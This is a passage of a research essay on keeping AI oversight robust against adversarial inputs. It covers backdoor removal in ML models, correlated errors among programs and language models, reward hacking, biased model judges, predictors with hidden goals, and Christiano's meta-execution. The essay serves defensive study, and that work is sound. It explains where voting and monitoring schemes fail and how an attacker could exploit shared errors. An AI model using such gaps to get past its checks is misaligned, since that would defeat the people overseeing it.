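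The attacker controls only x, and neither of the program's inputs reveals anything about x on its own. Even a complete list of the program's errors and unlimited time to simulate the system would not help the attacker, as long as the user picks each r after the attacker has chosen x. The method turns an agent that always fails on 1 percent of inputs into one that fails at most 2 percent of the time on every input, so voting can now correct failures that it could not correct before.

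The method also works for polynomials. If f is a quadratic and the arithmetic wraps around at a suitable prime number, then

f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r).

Each of the three inputs is random by itself, so an error rate of 1 percent becomes at most 3 percent. A polynomial of degree d needs d + 1 runs, so the bound reaches 50 percent at degree 49. Polynomials of higher degree therefore require a program with a lower error rate.

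All of this depends on an exact rule connecting the answer at x with the answers at random inputs. Each of those inputs must also look like an ordinary random input, because the program's low error rate applies only to such inputs. Nobody has such a rule for deciding whether an argument is sound. A random paraphrase doesn't qualify because it still contains the idea the attacker chose, and judging a random unrelated argument doesn't help to judge the original.

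Some precisely defined problems probably have no such rule either. Complexity theorists have proved that, if a widely believed conjecture is true, no rule that chooses all its random questions in advance works for NP-complete problems, a large class that includes many scheduling and routing puzzles. Some problems that appear to be even harder do have such a rule, so difficulty isn't the only thing that matters.

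### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to machine learning models with backdoors, hidden behaviours planted by a malicious developer. In its example, a tax authority buys a model that screens tax returns for fraud. The model is 90 percent accurate, but the developer sells tax evaders a way to get any return past it by changing a detail such as how the address is abbreviated. Goldwasser and other colleagues had shown in 2022 that a developer can sometimes hide a backdoor so well that finding it would require breaking standard cryptography.

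The new defence limits a backdoor's effect without looking for it. Goldwasser and colleagues compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Given a suspect model and an input, the defence produces nearly the same answer whether or not the model has a backdoor. More precisely, there is an ideal model that doesn't depend on the suspect one, and the defence's answer is close to the ideal model's on every input, including those the attacker chooses.

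Randomised smoothing can't offer this guarantee because it assumes that the model gives the right answer for most inputs near a given input. A developer who wants to control the answer for one input can corrupt the model's answers for all the inputs near it, and if that neighbourhood is small, the model's average accuracy barely changes. Goldwasser and colleagues instead query the model on random inputs spread over all possible inputs. The developer can't corrupt the answers to many of those without making the model visibly inaccurate.

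The formula of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld can't be applied directly to real measurements, which have limits and don't wrap around like the last two digits of a number. Adding or subtracting a random amount can therefore produce an impossible input, and the distribution of the result depends on the attacker's input. Goldwasser and colleagues solve this by picking two random points that lie on a straight line with the attacker's input. Each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the allowed region. If the true relationship is linear, extending the line through the model's answers at the two points gives the answer at the attacker's input. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional corrupted answers.

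The second point can't be chosen uniformly along the line. In a ball with 100 dimensions, half the volume lies in the outermost 0.7 percent of the radius. If the attacker's input is at the centre, nearly all random points are near the surface, and the method has to choose its points in the same proportions. Extending a line over such a distance magnifies errors by a factor roughly proportional to the number of dimensions. In the basic version of the method, to get an answer within δ of the ideal one in n dimensions, the model's error has to be below δ/(20n) on most inputs. For 100 dimensions, the model has to be 2,000 times as precise on typical inputs as the method's final answer. A more elaborate version reduces the magnification and stops the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down, but it assumes that the noise in the true data isn't malicious.

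The basic defence can still need far less data than training a new linear model, which would take a number of labelled examples at least proportional to n. The defence needs labelled examples only to check the model's accuracy, and the number of queries it makes to the model doesn't grow with n. A similar method handles polynomials of degree d, using d + 1 points on each line, although it magnifies errors by a factor that grows very quickly with d.

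For another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, the defence replaces the whole model. It uses the suspect model only to find which input patterns matter, then estimates their weights from trusted examples. An accurate model has to reveal the important patterns with or without a backdoor, so the developer has almost no influence over the replacement.

The defence requires no trust in the model, since the user can check its average accuracy on random examples. But the true relationship must be close to linear or belong to another family covered by the proofs, and the attacker must have no control over it. This is the kind of repair Christiano asked for, because it removes weaknesses that nobody has identified. It works because the user knows in advance what form the right answers take. Goldwasser and colleagues say they have no general description of the problems for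 which such a defence is possible.

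## Using agents that differ from one another

A group made of different agents might avoid the problem with copies, because an argument that misleads one agent might not mislead another. Let pA(x) and pB(x) be the chances that agents A and B fail on input x. For a fixed x, the two fail independently, so both fail with probability pA(x) × pB(x). Averaging this over random inputs gives, by the definition of covariance, a joint failure rate of

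mean(pA) × mean(pB) + Cov(pA, pB).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. If B is a copy of A, the covariance equals Var(p). Suppose instead that A and B are different agents, and each always fails on a fixed 1 percent of inputs. If these two sets of inputs overlap only as much as chance would predict, the covariance is zero and the agents fail together on one input in ten thousand, compared with one in a hundred for two copies. If the sets don't overlap at all, the covariance is −0.0001 and the agents never fail together.

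These are averages, and an attacker needs only one input that fools both agents, since it will work every time. Diversity can make that input harder to find, though. In the example with zero covariance, an attacker trying random inputs needs about 100 attempts to fool one agent and about 10,000 to fool both. Christiano would have considered a hundredfold increase per round a very good result. But an attacker who has found a trick that works on A will vary it until it also works on B. How much protection the second agent adds then depends on whether the two agents fail for the same reasons.

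### Programs written by separate teams

In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams each write a program to the same specification without talking to one another, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. The hope was that separate teams would make different mistakes.

*A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why having separate teams write programs isn't enough to make the programs fail independently. Of all the programs that teams might write for one specification, a share θ(x) fail on input x, and θ(x) is called the difficulty of x. Two separate teams are like two random draws from this collection, so both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over inputs, this is mean(θ)² + Var(θ), which is the same formula as for copies, except that the randomness comes from the choice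 of programmer instead of from sampling. The failures would be independent only if every input were equally difficult. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that everything depends on this variance, and that the quantities needed to calculate its effect on a real system are hard to estimate.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance of the two functions replaces the variance. Suppose half of all inputs are long and half are short. Programs written by one method fail on 2 percent of the long inputs and none of the short ones, and programs written by the other do the reverse. Each program then fails on 1 percent of all inputs. Two programs written by the same method fail together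 on 0.02 percent of inputs, twice the rate for independent failures, while two written by different methods never fail together. So programs written by different methods can, in theory, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to determine from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on a million inputs chosen to resemble real use. The programs were reliable, with six never failing, an average failure rate of 0.0007, and a worst rate of 0.009. But they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent,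 and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

Voting still helped a lot. Groups of three failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on only one or two.

Avizienis and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years. They said the programs were casual, undertested student work and the task was too small to allow much diversity. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. Their specification was short because it let the programmers choose the algorithms, whereas the critics' 64-page specification prescribed them in detail. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities,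 using methods close to the critics' own, also found that failures weren't independent. Knight and Leveson conceded that the results might have been different with professional programmers, but one participant with more than ten years of professional experience had made errors that coincided with those of a student with no professional experience.

Many of the programs' joint failures came from errors that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the program. All the correlated failures involved programs from both universities. This counts against the idea that agents with different flaws will be safe together, because some inputs are hard for almost any approach.

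### Was the negative reading fair?

Two different programs may be much more reliable together than either is alone, even if their failures aren't independent. Without independence, an engineer just can't multiply the two failure rates to get the rate for the pair. Many engineers concluded that software diversity doesn't work, a view that Littlewood and Rushby (2010) called "somewhat unfair" in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Airbus aircraft had flown for years with diverse flight-control software and apparently no critical failure, but it was hard to know how much diversity had helped any particular system.

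They proposed an arrangement that makes the calculation easier. Channel A is complex and certainly has faults, while channel B is so simple that its designers might prove it has none. Either channel can make the system safe. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant has a shutdown system of this kind, with about 100,000 lines of code in the primary channel and a much simpler hard-wired backup. The system can fail only if A fails on the input and B has a fault. Whether B has a fault doesn't depend on the input, so if both probabilities are known, multiplying them gives an upper bound on the system's chance of failure. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 percent chance that B has a fault, the chance that the system fails on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

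An attacker weakens this bound but doesn't remove it. The attacker can choose inputs on which A fails, which leaves only the 1 percent chance that B has a fault. But if B is perfect, no input fools both channels, however long the attacker searches. Nobody can prove that a language model is perfect, though it might be possible to prove it of a small program that enforces one exact rule.

### Forty-eight programs by AI

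In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

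The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to compute the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. It appeared in all three languages and in programs produced by several developers' tools.

As in 1986, voting helped anyway, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. About 68 percent of the groups never failed, and no group failed on more than 419 inputs. These numbers almost exactly match what would happen if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. A group would then adopt the mistake only if it included at least two of those 18 programs. An attacker who knew about the mistake could pick one of the 419 inputs and beat about 31 percent of the groups every time.

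If that is right, a vote of all 48 programs would have handled those inputs correctly, by 30 votes to 18. In a large group of different agents, the majority vote fails when an input fools more than half of them. Diversity helps the defender by keeping the share of fooled agents below one half, while the attacker tries to raise it.

### How similar AI models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, pairs of models did so 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models and another set of questions, most with ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer,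 with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time.

The more accurate two models were, the more their errors agreed, even if they had different developers and architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. It takes the models' observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance from two independent models with the same accuracy, and divides by the largest possible excess:

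(observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

The correction matters because two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on at least 81 percent of questions even if their errors are unrelated.

Some of this similarity could come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, every model that knows the right answer appears to make the same mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* checked for this in a test of rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5 percent of the key's answers as possibly wrong, but removing them barely changed the models' shared error. Two models' average errors on a question had a correlation of 0.83, or between 0.6 and 0.7 on measures less affected by extreme values. Repeated answers from a single model scattered independently around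 that model's own average, as one would expect of copies. On one set of questions, averaging 15 models didn't reduce their bias, though it would have reduced independent biases by a factor of almost four.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. An event nobody could have foreseen therefore counts as a shared error, even for forecasters who reasoned well and independently.

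In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

All of these tests used ordinary questions, but agents may fail together more often on unusual inputs, where an attacker is likely to look. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. The share of program pairs that failed together significantly more often than chance would predict was 66 percent on ordinary inputs and 72 percent on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem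 allows. Even when programs failed on different inputs, the cause was often the same. In one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most of the programs ignored how the input was laid out and relied on overall quantities such as the size of a grid.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that every member of a group of trained models remains exposed to attacks that transfer between models. Dbouk and Shanbhag's three image classifiers were vulnerable on many of the same inputs, even though they were trained to differ.

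### Which differences help

Nogueira and colleagues also compared ways of making the programs differ. They calculated how much a vote among three programs would improve reliability if the programs failed independently, and what share of that improvement the vote actually achieved.

| What was the same or different | Share achieved if all three were the same | Share achieved if they differed |
|---|---|---|
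| Prompt | 41% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Model | 27% | 44% |

Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution. Changing the model made the most difference, but the vote still achieved less than half of the possible improvement. The best pair of models had a reliability of 0.97, lower than the 0.98 of its stronger member alone.

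Two models can also differ only in their random seeds, the numbers that fix chance details of training such as the starting weights. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared the effects of changing the seed at two stages of training reward models, which learn to predict how people would rate an output. Developers first pretrain a network on a large body of text and then fine-tune it on human ratings. In the experiment, one reward model picked the output it scored highest from a batch, and other reward models then scored that output. Those that shared the first model's pretraining run overrated it too, even though they had been fine-tuned separately. Reward models from different pretraining runs agreed much less.

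Using several reward models together reduced reward hacking, in which training finds outputs that score well for bad reasons, but didn't eliminate it.

Later work found that a judge from another developer isn't necessarily neutral. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key, and all nine favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. Goel and colleagues also found that a strong model learned more from a weaker model's labels when the two were less alike.

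Using models from different developers seems to reduce shared errors less than one might hope. In Kim and colleagues' larger collection, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. In the smaller collection, sharing a company added only 2 points, a smaller effect than that of a moderate rise in either model's accuracy. In the estimation test, models from the same family weren't noticeably more alike than others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives plausible reasons why different companies' models make similar errors: the companies train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and check their work with the same tests. It recommends measuring independence directly, and again whenever a model changes.

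New prompts and new fine-tuning seeds do little, new pretraining runs do more, and the choice of model matters most among the differences tested in code. This order is rough because no single experiment compared them all. The biggest gap in the evidence is the effect of training data. Shared data is an obvious possible cause, but these studies didn't vary it while holding everything else fixed. Deliberately choosing a diverse group may not help much. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), the most diverse groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than equally capable groups, but the difference could have been due to chance.

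Iterated amplification makes it harder to keep the agents different, because each distillation produces only one agent to copy. To preserve the differences, developers would have to train several agents every round, preferably from separate pretraining runs. These agents would still all learn from the same group's answers, including any mistakes the group agreed on.

### A million predictors

A majority vote needs most of the agents to be right, but Christiano once described a scheme that needs only one. It was meant for training a reliable imitator of a person when some of the trained systems might secretly have other goals. As Eliezer Yudkowsky understood it, the developers would train a million predictors, different enough that at least one would have no goal except predicting the person faithfully. Whenever the predictions differed, the developers would ask the real person and discard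 the predictors that had been wrong. A bad predictor could cause harm only by disagreeing with the honest one, and any disagreement would prompt the developers to check with the person.

Yudkowsky first objected that running a million predictors takes a million times the computing power of one. He didn't believe any project could have such an advantage over its competitors. He would have been interested in a method that was about twenty times slower.

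He also thought the checks would need far too many samples. Nobody can predict exactly what a person will write, so each predictor spreads its probability over a vast number of possible messages. Suppose a bad predictor sets aside one millionth of its probability for harmful fakes and otherwise matches the honest one. Each real message then lowers its odds against the honest predictor by only about one part in a million. After n messages the odds have fallen by a factor of about

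e^(n / 1,000,000),

so it takes about seven million messages to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. With a million predictors, some will get lucky, and Yudkowsky raised the estimate to 14 million, possibly for each bad predictor. Each sample in his example takes a person a day, so 14 million of them would take one person about 38,000 years.

Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable, and thought that even a tenfold one was "almost totally doomed". He had mentioned the large ensemble as one of three possible techniques when asked how anyone could possibly solve the problem. Developers might not have to run every predictor separately, since one network might represent the whole ensemble implicitly. He also guessed that a cleverer test would need only a fixed number of samples for each bad predictor, and thought this was a tricky but manageable mathematical problem.

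By then, however, he had become quite pessimistic about implicit ensembles, partly because "a million predictors isn't enough". He now put more hope in verifying what a trained system would do and in understanding how it works internally. He didn't explain the remark, but the evidence on correlated errors suggests a possible reason. If the predictors all go wrong for the same reason, such as a flaw in the training method, a million of them may not include one that is honest.

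It is hard to predict how often a whole group of models will fail at once from correlations between pairs of them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured the share of questions that all 67 models it examined got wrong, which limits the accuracy of any method that picks one model's answer. On open-ended mathematics and programming problems, this share was 2.5 to 8.3 times as high as the pairwise correlations would suggest. On a set of hard science questions, it was close to zero when the models chose from a list of answers, but not when they had to write their own. In a large group, a model can pick the right answer from a list by luck, so multiple-choice tests may make the group look safer than it is.

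### Treating disagreement as a warning

A less demanding version of the same idea came up in 2018 in *Prize for probable problems*, a discussion in which Christiano offered prizes for criticisms of his approach. One participant worried that a miscommunication at any level of the hierarchy could spread through it. Another suggested asking subordinates to solve each problem in several different ways, then taking a majority vote or treating any disagreement as a sign of danger.

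Detecting an error is easier than finding the right answer. If two agents answer and the system accepts only matching answers, a bad answer gets through only if both agents fail in the same way, so the rate at which both fail is an upper bound on the rate of undetected errors. With any number of agents, this check detects an attack if at least one agent resists it, whereas a majority vote needs more than half of them to resist.

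Comparing different agents' answers catches fewer failures when the agents that fail tend to agree. With four options and wrong answers picked at random, two failing agents would disagree two thirds of the time. In Kim and colleagues' data they disagreed only 40 percent of the time, and on Colombian law 13 percent. An attacker usually wants one particular bad answer, such as approval of a harmful plan, and will push every agent towards it.

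The proposal in the thread also included varying how the problem is solved, while using the same kind of agent each time. Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest that new instructions alone would change little. The variation would have to make the agent rely on different evidence or a different method, as with Littlewood and Miller's two kinds of programmer.

Each extra agent adds to the cost. In the same thread, Christiano said he was aiming for an extra cost that becomes negligible relative to that of the AI system as the system grows, and that even a constant factor would make him pessimistic. Running three different agents on every question would triple the cost. A cheap agent could check an expensive one, but a weak checker will often disagree because it has made a mistake itself.

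False alarms are a problem even without an attacker. If two agents each err on 1 percent of questions and rarely on the same ones, they disagree on about 2 percent, so a task with 1,000 steps would raise about 20 alarms. An attacker can raise that number much higher, because any input that fools only one agent sets off an alarm. The system then has to stop, which may be all the attacker wants, or pass the question to an arbiter. If the arbiter is a person, they may have to read the attacker's text, which could exploit the human weaknesses the scheme was meant to guard against.

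## Breaking the input into parts that no attack fits

An arbiter who never saw all of the attacker's text would be harder to exploit. Christiano's main answer to the independence objection applies the same limit to every member of the group. Identical copies fail together when they all read the same attack, so he proposed splitting the input into pieces too small to contain an attack.

He calls the procedure meta-execution, and it gives copies pointers in place of most of the text. A pointer is a label, such as [1], for something stored elsewhere. A message consists of text and pointers to other messages, or to copies that can answer questions. A copy that reads "What is the smallest number in [1]?" can't tell how many numbers [1] holds.

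A copy can follow a pointer to see the message behind it, start a new copy, send a message to a copy and see the reply, or finish by sending its own reply. Its messages can include pointers it hasn't followed, so it can pass on material without reading it. The first copy receives the question "What should an agent in state [1] do after receiving input [2]?" The attacker's text is behind pointer [2], which this copy never has to follow.

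### Understanding a sentence that nobody reads

A system that has to decide whether to phone Anna receives the message "Anna is not playing solitaire", which contains the phrase that makes Christiano's imaginary agent fail. The group first works out that the input is a sentence with the list of words [3]. One copy then has to find out what a sentence with that list of words means.

Christiano described how it might do this in the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), a critique by Wei Dai, who followed his proposals closely. The copy tries every way of cutting the list in two, which for five words means four ways. For each cut, it asks other copies what each part might mean and how plausible each meaning is. It then asks what each pair of meanings would amount to together. All this time it sees only pointers to the two parts. The other copies cut up their parts in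 the same way, and a copy reads a word only when its list contains nothing else. For the right series of cuts, the work looks roughly like this:

| What a copy reads | What it replies |
|---|---|
| "solitaire" | a card game for one player |
| "playing", before a phrase that means [a] | the activity of taking part in [a] |
| "not", before a phrase that means [b] | the absence of [b] |
| "is", before a phrase that means [c] | the property of being in state [c] now |
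| "Anna" | a person called Anna |
| a name for [d], before a phrase that means [e] | the claim that [d] has [e] |

Here [a], [b], [c] and [e] point to the first four replies, and [d] points to the reply about Anna. A copy deciding whether to phone can ask whether someone with [e] is likely to be busy. Another copy looks one level down, finds a state [c], and asks about that. The group can reach a sensible answer even though no copy has read "not playing solitaire", or even two words of the message together.

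Christiano conceded that working through the whole tree of possible splits in one go would be exponentially slow. Dai's test sentence had 20 words, and there are about 1.8 billion ways to cut it in two and keep cutting each part in two until only single words remain. Christiano's solution is to spread the work over the rounds of iterated amplification. In one round, copies read single words, and the developers train a fast agent to give the group's answers about whole sentences. In the next, the group splits a thousand-word letter into sentences, and the new agent handles each sentence in one step. Because the new agent reads the whole sentence, it is safe only if it has learned to answer as the group would.

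When a copy answers a question, the software keeps the original as well as a new version with the exchange in its memory. Whoever asked can put the next question to either, so if a copy reads something harmful, an untouched original is still available.

Some copies read small pieces of the input directly, but most read something that depends partly on the attacker's text and partly on how other copies chose to represent it. The copies try not to write anything that might exploit a weakness in the reader, so an attack has to get past their efforts. Christiano hoped that this would make attacks harder to find, but he had no proof. He later added that meta-execution couldn't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

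People can stand in for the copies, so this approach can be tested without powerful AI. Christiano suggested picking a simple idea and checking whether a group of people could make decisions about inputs that contain it without any of them encountering it, even if someone wrote the inputs to convey it. He had become more optimistic after spending part of a summer on a programming project that used meta-execution, but this is one person's impression, and the project had no attacker.

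### Why splitting should raise the attacker's cost

Christiano later gave an argument that doesn't depend on any particular kind of attack. He assigns each question a complexity k. The simplest attack on a single copy has complexity k_A, and questions below complexity k₀ are too simple to split further. He assumes that k₀ is less than k_A and that the group splits every question above k₀ into strictly simpler ones.

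The indivisible questions are then all safe, because they are simpler than the simplest attack. If the group receives a question of complexity k_A, it splits the question, because k_A is above k₀. Every piece is simpler than the original question and therefore safe. Questions simpler than k_A are also safe, so an attack on the group has to be more complex than the simplest attack on one copy. The developers can then treat the group as a single agent and build a group out of such groups, which makes the simplest attack more complex again. Christiano hoped that eventually no attack of feasible complexity would remain.

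To define complexity, he imagined that someone asked him to pick a question at random. He would first choose at random among all the ways of picking questions that aren't actively evil. He might type random characters, for example, or ask about something that had happened in his life. Half the time, he would make up a question, consider how the group would answer it, and pick one of the subquestions that came up. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces question Q, then

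k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

Complexity is measured in bits, using logarithms to base 2. A question that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and each further bit halves the probability. An attack's complexity therefore reflects how many random draws it would take to find it. By this measure, a famous slogan is much simpler than the same number of words picked at random from a dictionary.

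An attacker may also have a family of attacks to choose from. Christiano defined the complexity of a distribution η over questions as the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) for any Q. Suppose a thousand versions of a trick work equally well, and each has a probability of one in a trillion under µ. A distribution that always picks the same version has a complexity of about 40 bits. One that picks randomly among the thousand has a complexity of about 30 bits, because finding any one of them takes about a billion draws from µ.

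Because k is a logarithm, adding to it multiplies the attacker's work. If every piece is at least one bit simpler than the question it came from, a single split makes the simplest attack at least one bit more complex, which at least doubles the number of draws needed to find one. Christiano wanted this kind of growth from each round. The requirement that pieces be "strictly simpler" is weaker. If they are simpler by only a thousandth of a bit, it could take a thousand rounds to double the attacker's work.

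### Five bits for sixteen subquestions

A piece of a question can be stranger than the whole, so breaking a question up doesn't always make it simpler in this sense. Christiano argues that the pieces usually are simpler because many different questions lead to the same subquestion. For example, "When did [a] happen?" might come up in working out whether [a] was a cause of the Great Depression or a consequence of the Spanish flu.

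Let Q′ be a subquestion, let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be all the questions that lead to it, and suppose each question has N subquestions. The random process picks a subquestion half the time. It then has a probability µ(Qᵢ) of starting from the parent Qᵢ, and a 1 in N chance of picking Q′ from among that parent's subquestions. Since the process can also produce Q′ in other ways,

µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

So Q′ is simpler than a particular parent Q if Q accounts for no more than 1/(2N) of the parents' total probability. Someone who saw only the subquestion should have at most that chance of guessing which question it came from. With 16 subquestions, the limit is 1 in 32, or 1 in 2⁵, so each subquestion has to discard about five bits of information about its parent. Discarding six bits would make the subquestion at least one bit simpler, which is enough for the doubling. With 1,024 subquestions, each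 has to discard eleven bits just to match its parent's simplicity.

This is why pointers matter so much. "When did [a] happen?" reads the same whether [a] is a war or a wedding, so it reveals little about the original question. If a subquestion instead quoted a long argument in full and asked whether it was sound, a reader could identify the original question almost with certainty, and the formula would give no reason to think the subquestion was any simpler.

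Christiano thought the real situation was better than the formula implies. If the attacker's questions vary, more parents can lead to each subquestion. Some subquestions are also so plain that a person would often think of them without starting from a larger question.

The argument depends partly on the definition, however. Half of all random draws are subquestions by construction, so any subquestion that comes up often counts as simple, including a dangerous one. If many innocent questions lead to the same harmful subquestion, that subquestion lowers k_A, perhaps below k₀, in which case the argument fails.

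Christiano wrote of his own definition, "There's no way that this is the right definition to use," but he expected a better one to be possible. He thought an important ingredient would be a way of splitting questions so that the links between subquestions and their parents form a small-set expander. In such a network, any small set of points has most of its links leading outside the set. A few subquestions would then link back to many possible parents, so they would reveal little about the attacker's input.

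The whole argument needs five things:

1. a procedure for splitting questions;
2. a suitable definition of complexity;
3. a reason to believe that the procedure splits every question above k₀ into strictly simpler ones;
4. a reason to believe that every question below k₀ is safe;
5. a reason to believe that a group of corrigible copies is itself corrigible.

Christiano had a working program for the procedure and a provisional definition of complexity. For the third item he had the calculation about parents, which holds only if subquestions discard enough information. He regarded the last item as an important open question, because a series of harmless steps can produce a harmful result.

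The third item assumes that large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano wrote that the prospects of iterated amplification seem to depend on whether they can. If some kinds of reasoning work but can't be split up in a way that people understand, the group must either read the inputs that call for such reasoning whole or do without it.

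### How many questions anyone can test

The claim that simple questions are safe is the easiest to check, because people can try them. Christiano's agent is a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist who knows about every risk anyone has thought of. One person writing a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce about two million.

At that rate, a hundred million questions would take the ten people 50 years. But Christiano guessed that people trying to find attacks would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. If so, they could do the equivalent of a hundred million random questions in between two and a half weeks and five years. One idea can also yield many questions, and they have to try only those that might be attacks.

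He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ random questions not containing an attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and he wasn't sure where in between attacks would start to appear. This puts k_A between about 27 and 100 bits. He would have been surprised if the search had found an attack on a careful overseer, and he thought developers could probably strengthen the overseer if it did. These are guesses about the outcome of an experiment he proposed.

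William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), calculated how little text these numbers allow. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives about 10⁸ possible two-word phrases, and phrases of about seven words reach 10³⁰. Ordinary English is more predictable, so he estimated a range of 10 to 38 words for it. For a greyscale image with 16 shades, the range is 6 to 24 pixels.

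Saunders contrasted two overseers. One takes between 15 minutes and a day over a task and reads as much of the input as time allows. The other can read only inputs from a fixed, finite list, whether they are the original question or replies from other copies. He had mostly pictured the first before he concluded that Christiano's approach was meant to use the second, and he warned that others could make the same mistake.

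Random testing can also miss rare attacks. If one simple question in a billion is an attack, a hundred million random questions would miss it about 90 percent of the time. If the agent is a neural network, studying its internal workings may eventually reveal more than such tests. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has developed an algorithm that uses the weights of a simple kind of network to estimate its average output on random inputs more efficiently than running it on samples. But the average can be excellent even if the network fails on a few inputs, so this kind of estimate would help most if it could also cover rare failures.

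### An argument that survives every inspection

Splitting a text into words offers no protection against an argument that is persuasive and wrong, because some copy eventually has to judge whether the argument is sound. Christiano imagined an agent whose beliefs reliably become more accurate when it hears arguments from humans, and asked what would happen if the arguments came from something much cleverer. Some might be "unreasonably compelling", convincing the agent without giving it good reasons. In the extreme case, such an argument might exist for almost any conclusion.

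To resist such arguments, the group has to split up the judging as well. A copy would ask "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" and decide how to answer before anyone reads x, a and b. Christiano believed that people could find procedures at least slightly more abstract than consulting their intuition about the whole argument, and that these would be more accurate. He thought this was mostly an empirical question that people could test without waiting for powerful AI.

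Christiano also needed a way to tell a good argument from one that merely persuades. If a person learns that they will hear an argument from a certain source, evaluate it correctly and end up believing X, they might as well believe X now. He therefore counted an evaluation as mistaken if someone who fully understood how it had gone wouldn't think it should have persuaded them.

After one part of the group finds an argument convincing, other copies can therefore check an outline of the evaluation, with lines such as "I concluded that [x] followed from [a] and [b]." If the outline seems sound but the conclusion is false, either a step is wrong because the small argument inside it was itself unreasonably compelling, or every step looks acceptable but the copies misjudge whether the whole sequence should convince anyone. In the first case, another round of amplification can split the faulty step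 further, just as it splits a sentence into words.

The danger in the latter case is what Christiano called a fixed point. An argument convinces the group, the outline of how it did so is also convincing, and so is the outline of how the group judged that outline, and so on without end. Further rounds wouldn't help against such an argument, so the scheme could be no more secure than the argument is hard to find. If finding it took a million units of work and each round would otherwise double the work an attacker needs, security would stop improving after about 20 rounds.

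Christiano found it very hard to construct a plausible example. He also wasn't sure such an argument should be called unreasonable, since it would convince the group for reasons the group endorsed at every level. He thought it much more likely that meta-execution couldn't evaluate arguments at all, and that people would have to judge them directly.

Ordinary errors can have this structure, though. Many people believe that after a run of heads, a coin is more likely to land tails. They would accept the inference in a particular case, and would also approve of an outline in which the evaluator "concluded that tails was due because heads had come up six times". More abstract outlines don't expose the error, because it is in a general rule that these people accept. A careful overseer wouldn't make this mistake, but might accept some subtler rule that is just as wrong. Every copy would accept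 it too, and an attacker would only have to find an argument that relied on it.

The outlines do catch some kinds of bad argument. A conspiracy theory often persuades by piling up detail until the reader is too absorbed to step back. A fresh copy sees only the outline, without that detail, so the outline alone would have to convince it.

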